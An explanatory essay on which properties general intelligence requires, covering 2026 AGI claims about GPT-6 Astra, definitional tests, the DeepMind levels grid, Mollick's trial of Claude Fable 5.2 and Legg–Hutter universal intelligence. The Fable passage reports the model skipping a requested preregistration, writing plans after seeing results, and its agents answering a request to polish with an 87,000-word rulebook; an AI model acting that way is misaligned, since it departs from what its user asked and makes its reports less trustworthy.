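# Which properties does general intelligence require? The criteria disputed in the AGI debate

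## What is in dispute, and what it means to require a property

Almost everyone agrees that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an artificial system that can do many kinds of task, as a person can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. They disagree about what else a system must have to count as one. Proposed requirements include lasting memory, efficient learning, reliability, economic value, a body, goals of its own and real understanding. Two people can agree on every fact about a machine and still disagree about whether it is an AGI, because they require different properties.

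### The claims of September 2026

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released a model called GPT-6 Astra. At the launch briefing its president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, though users could decide for themselves. He closed with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was not announcing a test result, and when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (The New Stack, quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he said that OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold" somewhere among the previous model, Astra and the next one.

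Three days after the launch, Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, wrote on X without hedging that "AGI has arrived." He did not define the term. He had also declared AGI in March, on Lex Fridman's podcast, where the test was whether an AI could create a company worth $1 billion. Roytburg (2026) points out in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* that the September post did not mention that test. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the field's claims, answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Huang also had a commercial interest. Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), which fairly adds that none of this makes the claim false.

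OpenAI's executives disagreed about how close the company was to AGI. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a column on a Chinese business site, counts three answers from three of them within ten days. Besides Brockman's answer, it cites the chief executive, Sam Altman, who said the company was not quite there, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen, who put it 80% of the way. The column treats the disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived, since a real arrival would end the argument. That inference is bad because it assumes everyone is waiting for the same event.

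A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research association, found in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Next Web, however, reports that Brockman used OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, the phrase leaves much undefined. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans it refers to, what the system must be smarter at, and with what tools and memory.

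The AGI Society then compared Astra's results with the tests that researchers had proposed over the decades, which vary widely. Alan Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The coffee test, which goes back to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a robot to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. Nils Nilsson's employment test covers jobs that people do for pay. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, drew up ten very different tasks and took success at eight of them as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. For Turing's test, the Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models, and nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions.

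The Society concludes that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Filling in the blanks in its table would not change that. A system might do every desk job in an office but be unable to work in an unfamiliar kitchen, and counting its passes and failures would not show whether general intelligence requires the kitchen work. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that the "G" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test. He may be right, but even a set of tests needs a reason for including each one, and that reason depends on an account of what general intelligence is. The disagreement also predates Astra, since a comment in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing models qualify.

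### Where the term came from

The people who coined the term "artificial general intelligence" left no agreed definition. Mark Gubrud, a physicist, used it in a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and international security, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, that can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and that can be used wherever an industrial or military operation would otherwise need a human mind. Around 2001 and 2002, a group of researchers that included Ben Goertzel, Pei Wang, Peter Voss and Eliezer Yudkowsky was looking for a title for a book about machines with general abilities. By Huxiu's account, they rejected "real AI" and "synthetic intelligence" before Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". About 2005, Gubrud pointed out in an online discussion that he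 had used the term first.

The group chose the name in protest, because "artificial intelligence" had come to cover chess programs and spam filters and they wanted a word for the field's original ambition. Goertzel told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that anyone who talked about building real thinking machines in those years was considered "a nutcase". In the preface to the 2007 book, Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin described systems that have some self-understanding and autonomous control of themselves, can solve varied problems in varied contexts, and can learn to solve problems unknown to them when they were made. Unlike Gubrud's definition, theirs includes self-understanding and omits industrial or military use. Both definitions list several properties without specifying which of them a system could lack and still qualify.

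The meaning of "AGI" has since drifted. Musser writes that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties. Many people now use "AGI" to mean an intelligence far above the human level. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, objects that this usage confuses how many kinds of task a system can do (breadth) with how well it does them (depth). A claim about one is not evidence about the other. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but, in his view, general.

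### The machines in question

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a passage. To do this well, it has to learn grammar and a good deal about the world. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and use tools such as a web browser.

Training sets the numbers inside the network, called weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. Astra's training material runs to 30 April 2026, according to *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*, on the Israeli news site ynet, so the events of May 2026 are not in its weights, even if many users have mentioned them to it since.

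New information reaches the model through the context window, the text and other input it can consider at one time. ynet reports that Astra's window holds about 1.05 million tokens (word fragments), enough for several novels. Anything outside the window doesn't affect the next answer unless it is put back in.

Often the harness puts it back in. The harness is the software around a model that feeds the model input, carries out its actions and may store its notes. The choice of harness can change a result a great deal. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games, the same model, Astra, scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that the scores differed because the harnesses let Astra keep different amounts of its own reasoning from one move to the next.

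Anyone who asks whether Astra is an AGI has to say whether "Astra" means the weights alone or the weights together with a harness and its stored notes. They also have to distinguish Astra from other systems it works with, because one system may not be able to do alone what several can do together. Within days of the September claims, OpenAI announced a proposed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, which added to the excitement about Astra. The AGI Society pointed out that a different, more capable internal model had produced the proof, and that Astra had helped to formalise and check it.

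### What "must have" can mean

"An AGI must have X" can mean at least four different claims, and much of the debate consists of people answering one of them with an argument about another. A cook is a useful first example because cooking is less contested than intelligence.

A constitutive requirement is a property that a thing must have to count as a member of a kind. For example, a cook must be able to turn raw ingredients into edible food. Someone who cannot do this is not a cook, even with a diploma or a job in a famous restaurant.

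Nearly every good cook has spent years practising. Practice is an enabling condition, something a person needs in order to acquire the skill but not necessarily to have it. If somebody woke up tomorrow with a master cook's skill and no history of practice, their dinner would be just as good, and it would be odd not to call them a cook. This matters for AI because people often argue from how humans become intelligent (with a body, through a childhood, by trial and error) to what intelligence is, without giving the further argument this step needs.

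Old burns on the forearm are an indicator of cooking skill, meaning they are evidence of the skill but not part of it. Indicators can mislead in both directions, since clumsy people get burned and some fine cooks are careful. Benchmark scores are also indicators. Greg Kamradt, president of the foundation that runs ARC-AGI-3, wrote that reaching the maximum score on that benchmark would not be "proof of achieving AGI", as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. His caution was right and applies to every benchmark, because a score is not the kind of thing that can be a constitutive requirement.

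A threshold is a point on a scale, not a further property. A hungry family and a restaurant critic can mean the same thing by cooking but will disagree about how many dishes a cook must manage, how good they must be, and how often one may go wrong. Because breadth and depth are separate scales, a complete threshold has to fix a point on each. When Brockman talks of crossing "most people's AGI threshold", he assumes that the open question is how far along the scale Astra has come. Many of his critics think the machine lacks something that no amount of progress along that scale would supply. Where to set the threshold is also partly a matter of choice. Goertzel, who did as much as anyone to spread the term "AGI", calls the human level "an arbitrary point".

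One remark can carry several of these meanings. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not need to devour the entire internet. As a constitutive claim, this means that learning from little data is part of what intelligence is, so a system that learned from the entire internet would fall short however well it performed. The remark could also be a claim about indicators, meaning that the need for so much data is a sign that the system has memorised where it seems to reason. Direct evidence of reasoning on new problems would answer that concern, but not the constitutive claim. Or the remark could be about a threshold, meaning that the entire internet is too much data. It is unclear from the remark alone which of these Bach meant.

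### Three tests for a demand

The three tests below are this reference's own working tools for judging the constitutive claim, not an official method. They draw on work about how to define things and work about how to compare machines with people.

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a vague everyday concept with an exact one, and gave four standards for it. The new concept should be similar to the old one, so that it covers most of the cases people had in mind. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant that it allows people to state many general truths. It should be as simple as the other standards permit. His example was "fish", which in older everyday speech included whales because they live in water. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept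 that excludes whales, which is less similar to the everyday concept but much more fruitful.

Pei Wang, one of the researchers from the 2002 discussions, applied these standards to "intelligence" in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He sorted existing definitions by the respect in which each requires a machine to resemble a human mind: brain structure, outward behaviour, the capacity to solve hard problems, particular cognitive functions, or underlying principles. All of them are somewhat similar to ordinary usage, so similarity alone is not enough to choose between them. Wang also insisted that the choice has practical consequences, because researchers who adopt different definitions end up building different things.

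This work leads to the derivation test. A demand passes if it follows from an account of general intelligence that someone could state independently of what current machines fail at. None of Carnap's four standards refers to the shortcomings of current machines, so a definition should not depend on those shortcomings either. Suppose people in a village understand a cook as someone who turns ingredients into good food. A newcomer does this very well with stock from a carton, and the neighbours then say that real cooks boil their own bones. That requirement does not follow from their account of cooking. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* accuses Marcus and other critics of moving the goalposts, which amounts to saying that their demands fail this test.

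Deriving a requirement from an account of intelligence has a weakness as a test, because anyone can start with the requirement and write an account that implies it. People also sometimes learn what general intelligence involves by watching a machine succeed at a task without it. Many once thought that playing chess at the highest level required general intelligence. Programs then did it by searching through enormous numbers of positions, and the criterion lost its appeal. Musser describes the field as having redrawn the boundary after each such advance. Some of that was evasion, but in the case of chess it also reflected a discovery about what the game requires. A requirement proposed only after a machine has met the previous one deserves suspicion, but the timing doesn't show that it is wrong.

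The other two tests draw on Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf's *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (2024). The paper relies on a distinction from psychology between competence, the ability itself, and performance, what a subject does on a given occasion. One bias is to treat a machine's failure on a test as proof that it lacks the competence, when the cause may be incidental, such as an awkwardly worded question or too little room to work out the answer. The second bias is to discount a machine's success because it used a different method from the one people use.

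A case from research on grammar shows how the bias about failure arises. Earlier experimenters had compared people and language models on sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, and the people did better. Andrew Lampinen of DeepMind noticed that the human subjects had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave larger models a short prompt with a few examples, they did better than the people had.

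From this bias comes the equal-treatment test: would people deny general intelligence to a human who lacked the property? Walsh said that he would eat his hat if there were not trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He would probably keep his hat, but a colour-blind professor also fails at things that most eight-year-olds find trivial. The Marcus–Brundage list includes an Oscar-calibre screenplay, and as a requirement that would disqualify nearly everyone alive. (Marcus and Brundage offered their list as evidence of generality, so the objection counts only against people who turn it into a requirement.)

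The trouble with equal treatment is that a human who lacks one ability still has many others that people take for granted. A cook who has lost her sense of smell remains a cook. She can still taste salt, see when the onions have browned, remember how the dish went last time and ask somebody whether the fish is off. A machine with no sense of smell may lack all of those abilities too. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* points out that AI abilities do not come in the same bundles as human ones, so an IQ test may not measure in a machine what it measures in a person. Musser reports that people who lose language through brain damage can still do mathematics and play chess, because language is a separate faculty in humans, whereas Agüera y Arcas holds that language and reasoning are not cleanly separated in LLMs. If he is right, the human cases reveal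 little about what a language failure means in an LLM. The test shows at most that lacking one ability does not by itself disqualify a system. It leaves open whether lacking several together would.

The bias about success leads to the substitution test, which checks whether a different means could do the same job. A cook who reads the recipe from a card makes the same stew as one who knows it by heart. Brockman applied a version of this test when his Stratechery interviewer asked whether AGI needs a model that learns continuously. He said it was one of the "details" whether memory has to be in the weights or can be in a scratchpad that the model writes and rereads. He cared about whether the system behaves like something that can learn from its user and adapt.

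He may be right about scratchpads, but whether a substitute works depends heavily on how we describe the job. A recipe card will do if the job is to have the recipe available, but not if it is to notice halfway through that the sauce is splitting and know from experience how to save it. Almost anything can qualify as a substitute if the description is loose enough, and nothing can if it is strict enough. A substitute may also match the original in every case tried so far and then fail in the next. Some philosophers hold that intelligence lies in how a system arrives at its answers. For them, the substitution test begs the question because it assumes from the outset that the means are replaceable.

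## The view that broad human-level competence is enough

The simplest account of general intelligence requires only that a system handle many different kinds of cognitive task about as well as a person does. On this account, how the system arrives at its answers doesn't matter. Four scholars from philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science argue on this basis that today's LLMs already qualify, in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), a comment published in *Nature* in February.

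### The argument in *Nature*

They start from a common informal definition, on which a generally intelligent system can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. The argument then has four steps:

1. Humans have general intelligence. They are the example on which nearly everyone agrees.
2. What they have is breadth with enough depth, meaning ability in many domains and more than a superficial grasp of each.
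3. People recognise general intelligence in one another from behaviour. Nobody looks inside a colleague's head before crediting her with it.
4. LLMs now behave in ways that would be ample evidence in a person, so by the same standard they have general intelligence too.

The authors set aside the view that nobody, humans included, has general intelligence, because they think it too remote from most discussion of AI. Kenny Easwaran, in a reader's comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, called this the important step. He doubted that Alan Turing, whom the authors invoke, would have taken it, since Turing's clear idea of universality was about computation. But Turing's opinion matters little here, because the dispute about AGI is mostly about whether machines have what people have, and whether people have general intelligence is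 a different question.

How much breadth and depth is enough? Erika Johnson, who described the argument for the University of California, lists mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative tasks among the domains. To keep the bar at a human height, Chen and colleagues name four things that general intelligence does not need:

- **Perfection.** Few people have perfect knowledge even of their own speciality.
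- **Universality.** No individual can do every cognitive task.
- **Likeness to humans.** The human brain is only one kind of cognitive architecture.
- **Superintelligence.** A system can have human abilities without exceeding them.

The equal-treatment test supports most of this list. If general intelligence required perfection, universality or superintelligence, no living person would have it. But the test can't rule out likeness to humans as a requirement, because every human meets it. The case against that requirement rests instead on imagined minds, such as aliens and oracles, which people would readily call intelligent.

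Chen and colleagues sort their evidence about LLMs into three tiers. The Turing-test tier consists of basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. They hold that the best LLMs have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third, since so few humans reach it. Johnson cites a March 2025 study in which judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they identified the actual humans as human.

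The authors add that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than this. That is true, but an LLM's abilities don't come in the bundles familiar from people, so step three needs a wider sample of behaviour from a machine than from a person. Chen and colleagues go some way towards supplying one by drawing on several fields. An odd failure within such a sample need not be decisive, since, as *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues, a very capable system may fail at something obvious without lacking general intelligence. (No sample would satisfy the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who objects that a large enough look-up table could give all the right answers with no intelligence at all.)

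### The same claim in 2023

Agüera y Arcas and the Stanford computer scientist Peter Norvig made much the same claim about much weaker models in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023). They granted that ChatGPT and its rivals invented court cases and made mistakes in simple arithmetic. They still thought that people would one day recognise these models as the first AGIs, just as people now recognise ENIAC, built in 1945, as the first general-purpose electronic computer, even though later computers were faster and more reliable.

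Agüera y Arcas and Norvig found the models general in five respects. The models could discuss any topic that people write about online, and could perform many tasks, from summarising to customer service. Some handled images, sound and video as well as text. They conversed in dozens of languages and could translate even between pairs for which the training data contained no example translations. They could also take instructions for a new task in the prompt, which the two researchers considered especially important. A user can explain, for instance, that "equiantonyms" are opposites with the same number of letters, and then ask for some. A model that can work from a description is not limited, as a narrow system is, to the tasks its engineers had in mind.

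The comparison with ENIAC makes a low standard of depth look more natural than it is. A computer is general-purpose if it can run any program given enough time and memory, so even a slow one can be fully general. Nobody has shown anything similar for intelligence. A model that accepts any instruction may carry out many of them badly, and more time will not necessarily help.

Their method for handling critics holds up better. They distinguish prescriptive critics, who say that an AGI must pass a test and also work in a certain way (by manipulating symbols, say), from empirical critics, who say that a certain kind of machine will never pass. A machine of that kind that passes a well-made test refutes the empirical critics. They reply to the prescriptive critics that passing should be enough, and that if it isn't, somebody should improve the test. Like the substitution test, this reply assumes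 that the inner process doesn't matter, which is what the prescriptive critics dispute.

### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind agreed in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023) that generality is crucial, but they wanted to measure performance as well. They argued that if a model can write code but often gets it wrong, its generality is not yet good enough. Their framework is a grid with two columns for breadth, narrow and general, and six rows for depth of performance.

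| Level | Performance on most tasks in its range | Narrow examples | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | Not rated | Calculator software | Online crowd work by humans |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
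| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" was the level that best matched most earlier definitions. They placed Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition at the Emerging level, and the definition in OpenAI's charter, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, closer to Virtuoso.

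The Competent level is harder to reach than its name suggests. The percentiles compare a system only with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is measured against that of fluent, literate adults. A typical person can't write software, read an X-ray or speak Mandarin. If the test were a long list of specialised tasks like these, she would score below the median practitioner on nearly all of them, and no human would count as a Competent general intelligence. Chen and colleagues compare LLMs with individual people, so they can judge a system to be generally intelligent even if it is still at the Emerging level on this grid.

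Behind the grid are six principles, which Morris and colleagues drew from a review of nine earlier definitions and related proposals:

- **Capabilities, not processes.** A definition should concern what a system can do, so an AGI need not think as humans do or be conscious.
- **Generality and performance.** It should measure both.
- **Cognitive and metacognitive tasks, but not physical ones.** Physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not a prerequisite. Metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, are.
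- **Potential, not deployment.** A system that can do the work qualifies even if legal, social or safety concerns keep it out of use.
- **Ecological validity.** Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, including tasks with social or artistic value.
- **The path, not a single endpoint.** Several levels are more informative than one finishing line.

The case for capabilities over processes is largely practical. Morris and colleagues point out that scientists have no agreed way to detect consciousness in a machine, and that what a machine can do is easier to measure and matters more for its effects. These are good reasons to measure capabilities, but they do not show that process is irrelevant to intelligence. Morris and colleagues allow that process-based measures may matter to future definitions once researchers better understand how neural networks work internally.

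The requirement to learn has a firmer basis. Nobody can prepare a system in advance for every use, so a system that could not learn new skills would soon face tasks it could not do. This reasoning does not depend on the failings of any particular machine, so it passes the derivation test. Even an account based on competence must therefore include some form of learning among the abilities it requires.

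### Which demands the view rejects

Taken together, these three works reject most of the properties in dispute:

- **Perfect reliability:** people misremember and reason badly too.
- **Efficient learning:** slow training does not make the resulting skill any worse.
- **Economic value:** profit is a possible product of general intelligence, and a capable system may never go into use.
- **Landmark discoveries:** very few humans make one.
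- **A body:** Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not reduce his intelligence.
- **Goals of its own:** an oracle that answered only when asked could still be intelligent.
- **Understanding beyond performance:** in other people, too, we infer understanding from behaviour.
- **Consciousness:** it would not change a system's measured competence at any task.

It is less clear whether this view requires lasting memory. If only capabilities matter, Brockman's scratchpad should be enough. But a system that must learn new skills has to retain them at least long enough to use them, and the principle that only capabilities matter does not specify how long that is.

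### How many gaps "general" can tolerate

The weak point of the view is the vagueness of "almost" in "almost all cognitive tasks". Chen and colleagues answer that any exact threshold would be arbitrary and that people recognise clear cases without one. This is partly right, since people can recognise a forest without being able to say how many trees make one. But LLMs far exceed most people at some tasks and do worse than a child at others, so clear cases such as a pocket calculator and a person give little guidance on how to classify them.

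Morris and colleagues do not specify which tasks count, what proportion of them a system must master, or whether some are compulsory. They expect the proportion to be very high but below 100%, since individual humans' abilities are uneven too. Yet they also write that identifying tasks that people can typically do and a system cannot is enough to show that the system is not an AGI at a given level. Read strictly, this would require a system to master every task that people can typically do.

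In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) propose five levels of generality. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of such schemes, they criticized the DeepMind grid for treating generality as all or nothing. Five levels describe an uneven system better than two, but someone still has to decide at which level "general" begins. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, adds that the DeepMind framework has no fixed procedure for revising its levels or choosing its benchmarks, and that both remain tied to the laboratory that wrote it. This gives a company that builds the models a say in which failures count.

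Gaps between LLMs and humans also disappear when a definition of AGI excludes the tasks where they occur. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, pointed out that Chen and colleagues define AGI by what humans can do and then call it anthropocentric to include tasks that involve the body. They can reply that moving one's limbs is not a cognitive task, but then their argument depends heavily on what counts as "cognitive". A commenter at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* similarly complained that Chen and colleagues lower the bar when it suits them. They excuse an LLM from matching specialists because no human masters every field, the commenter said, although no human has an LLM's memory, data or energy supply either. That objection has force against a claim about how efficiently LLMs use their resources, but it doesn't bear on whether they can do the tasks.

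Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, a strong model that Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, and tried to find the gaps in its abilities. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He says this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, which involve more than a computer. His definition is close to "Competent AGI" but covers fewer tasks.

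Some of the results were impressive without qualification. Mollick asked Fable to turn his tiny USB keyboard, which had a few light-up keys, a knob and a joystick, into a game console. He could find no public instructions for this. The model read the code of the two programs that control the keyboard and wrote six working games on its first attempt.

Mollick also asked Fable for a business that would earn $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment salespeople about park and water projects before bidding opens. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, would have been impressed by such a plan from a team of MBA students. But he stopped before the launch, so the trial shows that Fable can plan a business but not whether it can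 run one.

The weaknesses were clearer in a project on literature. In 1941, the poet W. H. Auden taught a notoriously hard university course with 6,000 pages of reading, and Mollick asked for a fun version. Fable built a site with a piece on each of the 35 major works. Mollick checked it, partly with other AIs, and found no major errors, but the first version was joyless. After he complained, the model produced a childish game about ringing bells. It also wrote confident readings of the poems that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. The model fixed each problem in minutes but had identified none of them itself.

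A research paper by Fable went wrong in a similar way. Fable found that company registrations rose about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Several later measures of business activity showed no comparable change, which suggests that many of the extra companies did little. Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from a second-year PhD student, but it ran to 182 pages because the model answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had asked Fable to preregister the study by publicly committing to its hypothesis and methods beforehand, but it did not, and it wrote some of its plans after seeing earlier results.

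*沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese report on the trial, describes the oddest failure. Fable directed a group of AI agents that built 328 three-dimensional worlds in two days. The quality was uneven, so Mollick told Fable to stop making new worlds and polish the existing ones. Within days, the agents had set up a bureaucracy with an 87,000-word rulebook.

Mollick concludes that Fable is "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI", because in many tasks some part of the work still falls well below human ability. The gaps are now in taste, judgment and knowing when to stop, rather than simple errors or hallucinations. His evidence comes from one person's trial on tasks he chose, and no human has fully checked the research paper. It is probably strongest for business plans and business research, where Mollick is an expert. Stephen Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the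 demonstration convincing but could not afford to test the model on such tasks himself.

His findings are a problem for any method that counts tasks. Such a method would catch the gap in a cook who can't bake, but it would miss the gap in a cook who can make everything but can't tell when a dish is done, even though somebody has to stand beside her all evening. Fable's gaps are more like the second cook's. Mollick guessed that a few hours of human work a week would be enough to make a real attempt at the business. That is a small amount of help, but it is also a sign that the model could not yet do without it.

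Whether such gaps disqualify Fable depends on which version of the view one holds. Many people who have poor taste or can't stop revising are still considered generally intelligent, so Fable easily meets Chen and colleagues' standard. It falls short of Mollick's standard because he compares it with experts. For Morris and colleagues, the more serious problem would be that Fable did not notice its own mistakes, since they treat knowing when to ask for help as a prerequisite. Fable's record on this is mixed, because it did ask before sending records requests to local governments.

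The label "jagged AGI" leaves open how uneven a system's abilities can be before it no longer counts as AGI. Willison (2025) quotes Mollick using it in April 2025 for o3 and Gemini 2.5, models so unreliable that users often needed human expertise to know where they worked. The label was the same nineteen months later, although the gaps had changed a great deal. The choice of tasks matters at least as much as the label. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig limited their claim to tasks with "quantifiable performance", and most of what Mollick found missing in Fable is hard to quantify.

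## The view that general intelligence is the ability to adapt

The competence view treats learning as one of many required abilities. Many researchers give it a larger role and define intelligence by how well a system handles tasks that are new to it. On this adaptation view, intelligence consists of learning, and competence is the result.

The two views differ over a young child, who learns fast but knows little and does worse than an adult at almost everything. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, ask whether she is as intelligent as the adult. They argue that someone who solves a hard problem immediately may just be experienced, and that someone with unlimited time may just be patient enough to try every possible answer. For them, intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

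### Earning reward in unfamiliar environments

Shane Legg, who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", and the theorist Marcus Hutter began with ten definitions of human intelligence, mostly by psychologists. The definitions share the idea of someone pursuing a goal, with more or less success, in surroundings they do not fully know. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then expressed each part mathematically.

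In their model, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent has to work out its goal from the rewards alone.

One of their examples is a guessing game. In each round somebody tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best guess is always 1, which wins half the time. If the coins nearly always land heads, 2 is better, and a good player notices this after a few rounds and switches. A player who can only guess 1 does as well as anyone when the coins are fair, so both versions of the game are needed to show that she cannot adapt.

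The full measure combines an agent's results from every environment that a computer program could simulate. There are infinitely many of these, so they cannot all count equally. The weight of each one depends on K, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. To see what K measures, compare two long strings of digits. A trillion zeros have a small K, because a very short program can print them. A long random string has a large K, because no program much shorter than the string itself will do. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so a K of 10 gives a weight of 2^(−10), or about a thousandth. The formula is:

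Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, which is assumed never to exceed 1. Σ means adding up the results for all environments. The total, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that favoured such polynomials would do badly in simple environments, which have the largest weights. An environment with a large K can still be easy. An elaborate world that gave the full reward whatever the agent did would have a huge K, but success in it would take no effort.

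Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI has the highest possible score. It considers every environment consistent with its history, weights each by 2^(−K), and picks the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in general. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score, although one could estimate it from a sample of environments.

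### How the weights can reverse a ranking

Suppose that only three environments exist, A, B and C, with K values of 1, 2 and 3. Their weights are then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist earns the full reward in A and nothing in the others, while a generalist earns half the reward in all three. The specialist scores 1/2 × 1 = 0.5, and the generalist scores less, (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8) × 0.5 = 0.4375. If the weights were reversed, so that A had 1/8 and C had 1/2, the specialist would score only 0.125 and the generalist would still score 0.4375.

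| Weights of A, B and C | Specialist (1, 0, 0) | Generalist (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | 0.5 | 0.4375 |
| 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 | 0.125 | 0.4375 |

So the measure does not directly require breadth. An agent that succeeds in more environments usually scores higher because it has more rewards to add up, but success in one heavily weighted environment can outweigh success in many others. Legg and Hutter give the chess computer Deep Blue a very low score because it can only play chess. They rank it below a crude learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. They are probably right, since describing chess takes many bits in most programming languages. But in a language with a one-bit command for chess, Deep Blue would be in the same position as the specialist in the first row of the table.

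K depends on the choice of language, technically called the reference machine. Changing the language changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. In the toy case, though, a change of two bits is enough to turn 1/2 into 1/8 and reverse the ranking. Legg and Hutter knew that the choice could affect how agents compare, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the language was simple.

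Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They take any fixed behaviour that a computer could follow, such as doing nothing, and construct an environment that runs normally as long as the agent sticks to it. If the agent ever deviates, the reward drops to zero forever. They then choose a language in which this environment has nearly all the weight. An AIXI that uses this language will do nothing for as long as doing nothing brings a little reward, because it expects any other action to end all reward. It never discovers that this expectation is wrong, because it would have to try another action to find out.

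If the prescribed behaviour is bad enough, this AIXI scores close to the minimum in an ordinary language. Conversely, there is a language in which an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

One can object that nobody would use such a language, and Leike and Hutter agree that their examples are unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural language. One could require a short translation to and from some standard language, but then somebody has to choose the standard. This requirement would also give only limited protection against bad languages. If AIXI is to stick to the prescribed behaviour whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, then by Leike and Hutter's formula, ten extra bits are enough to run ordinary programs in the bad language.

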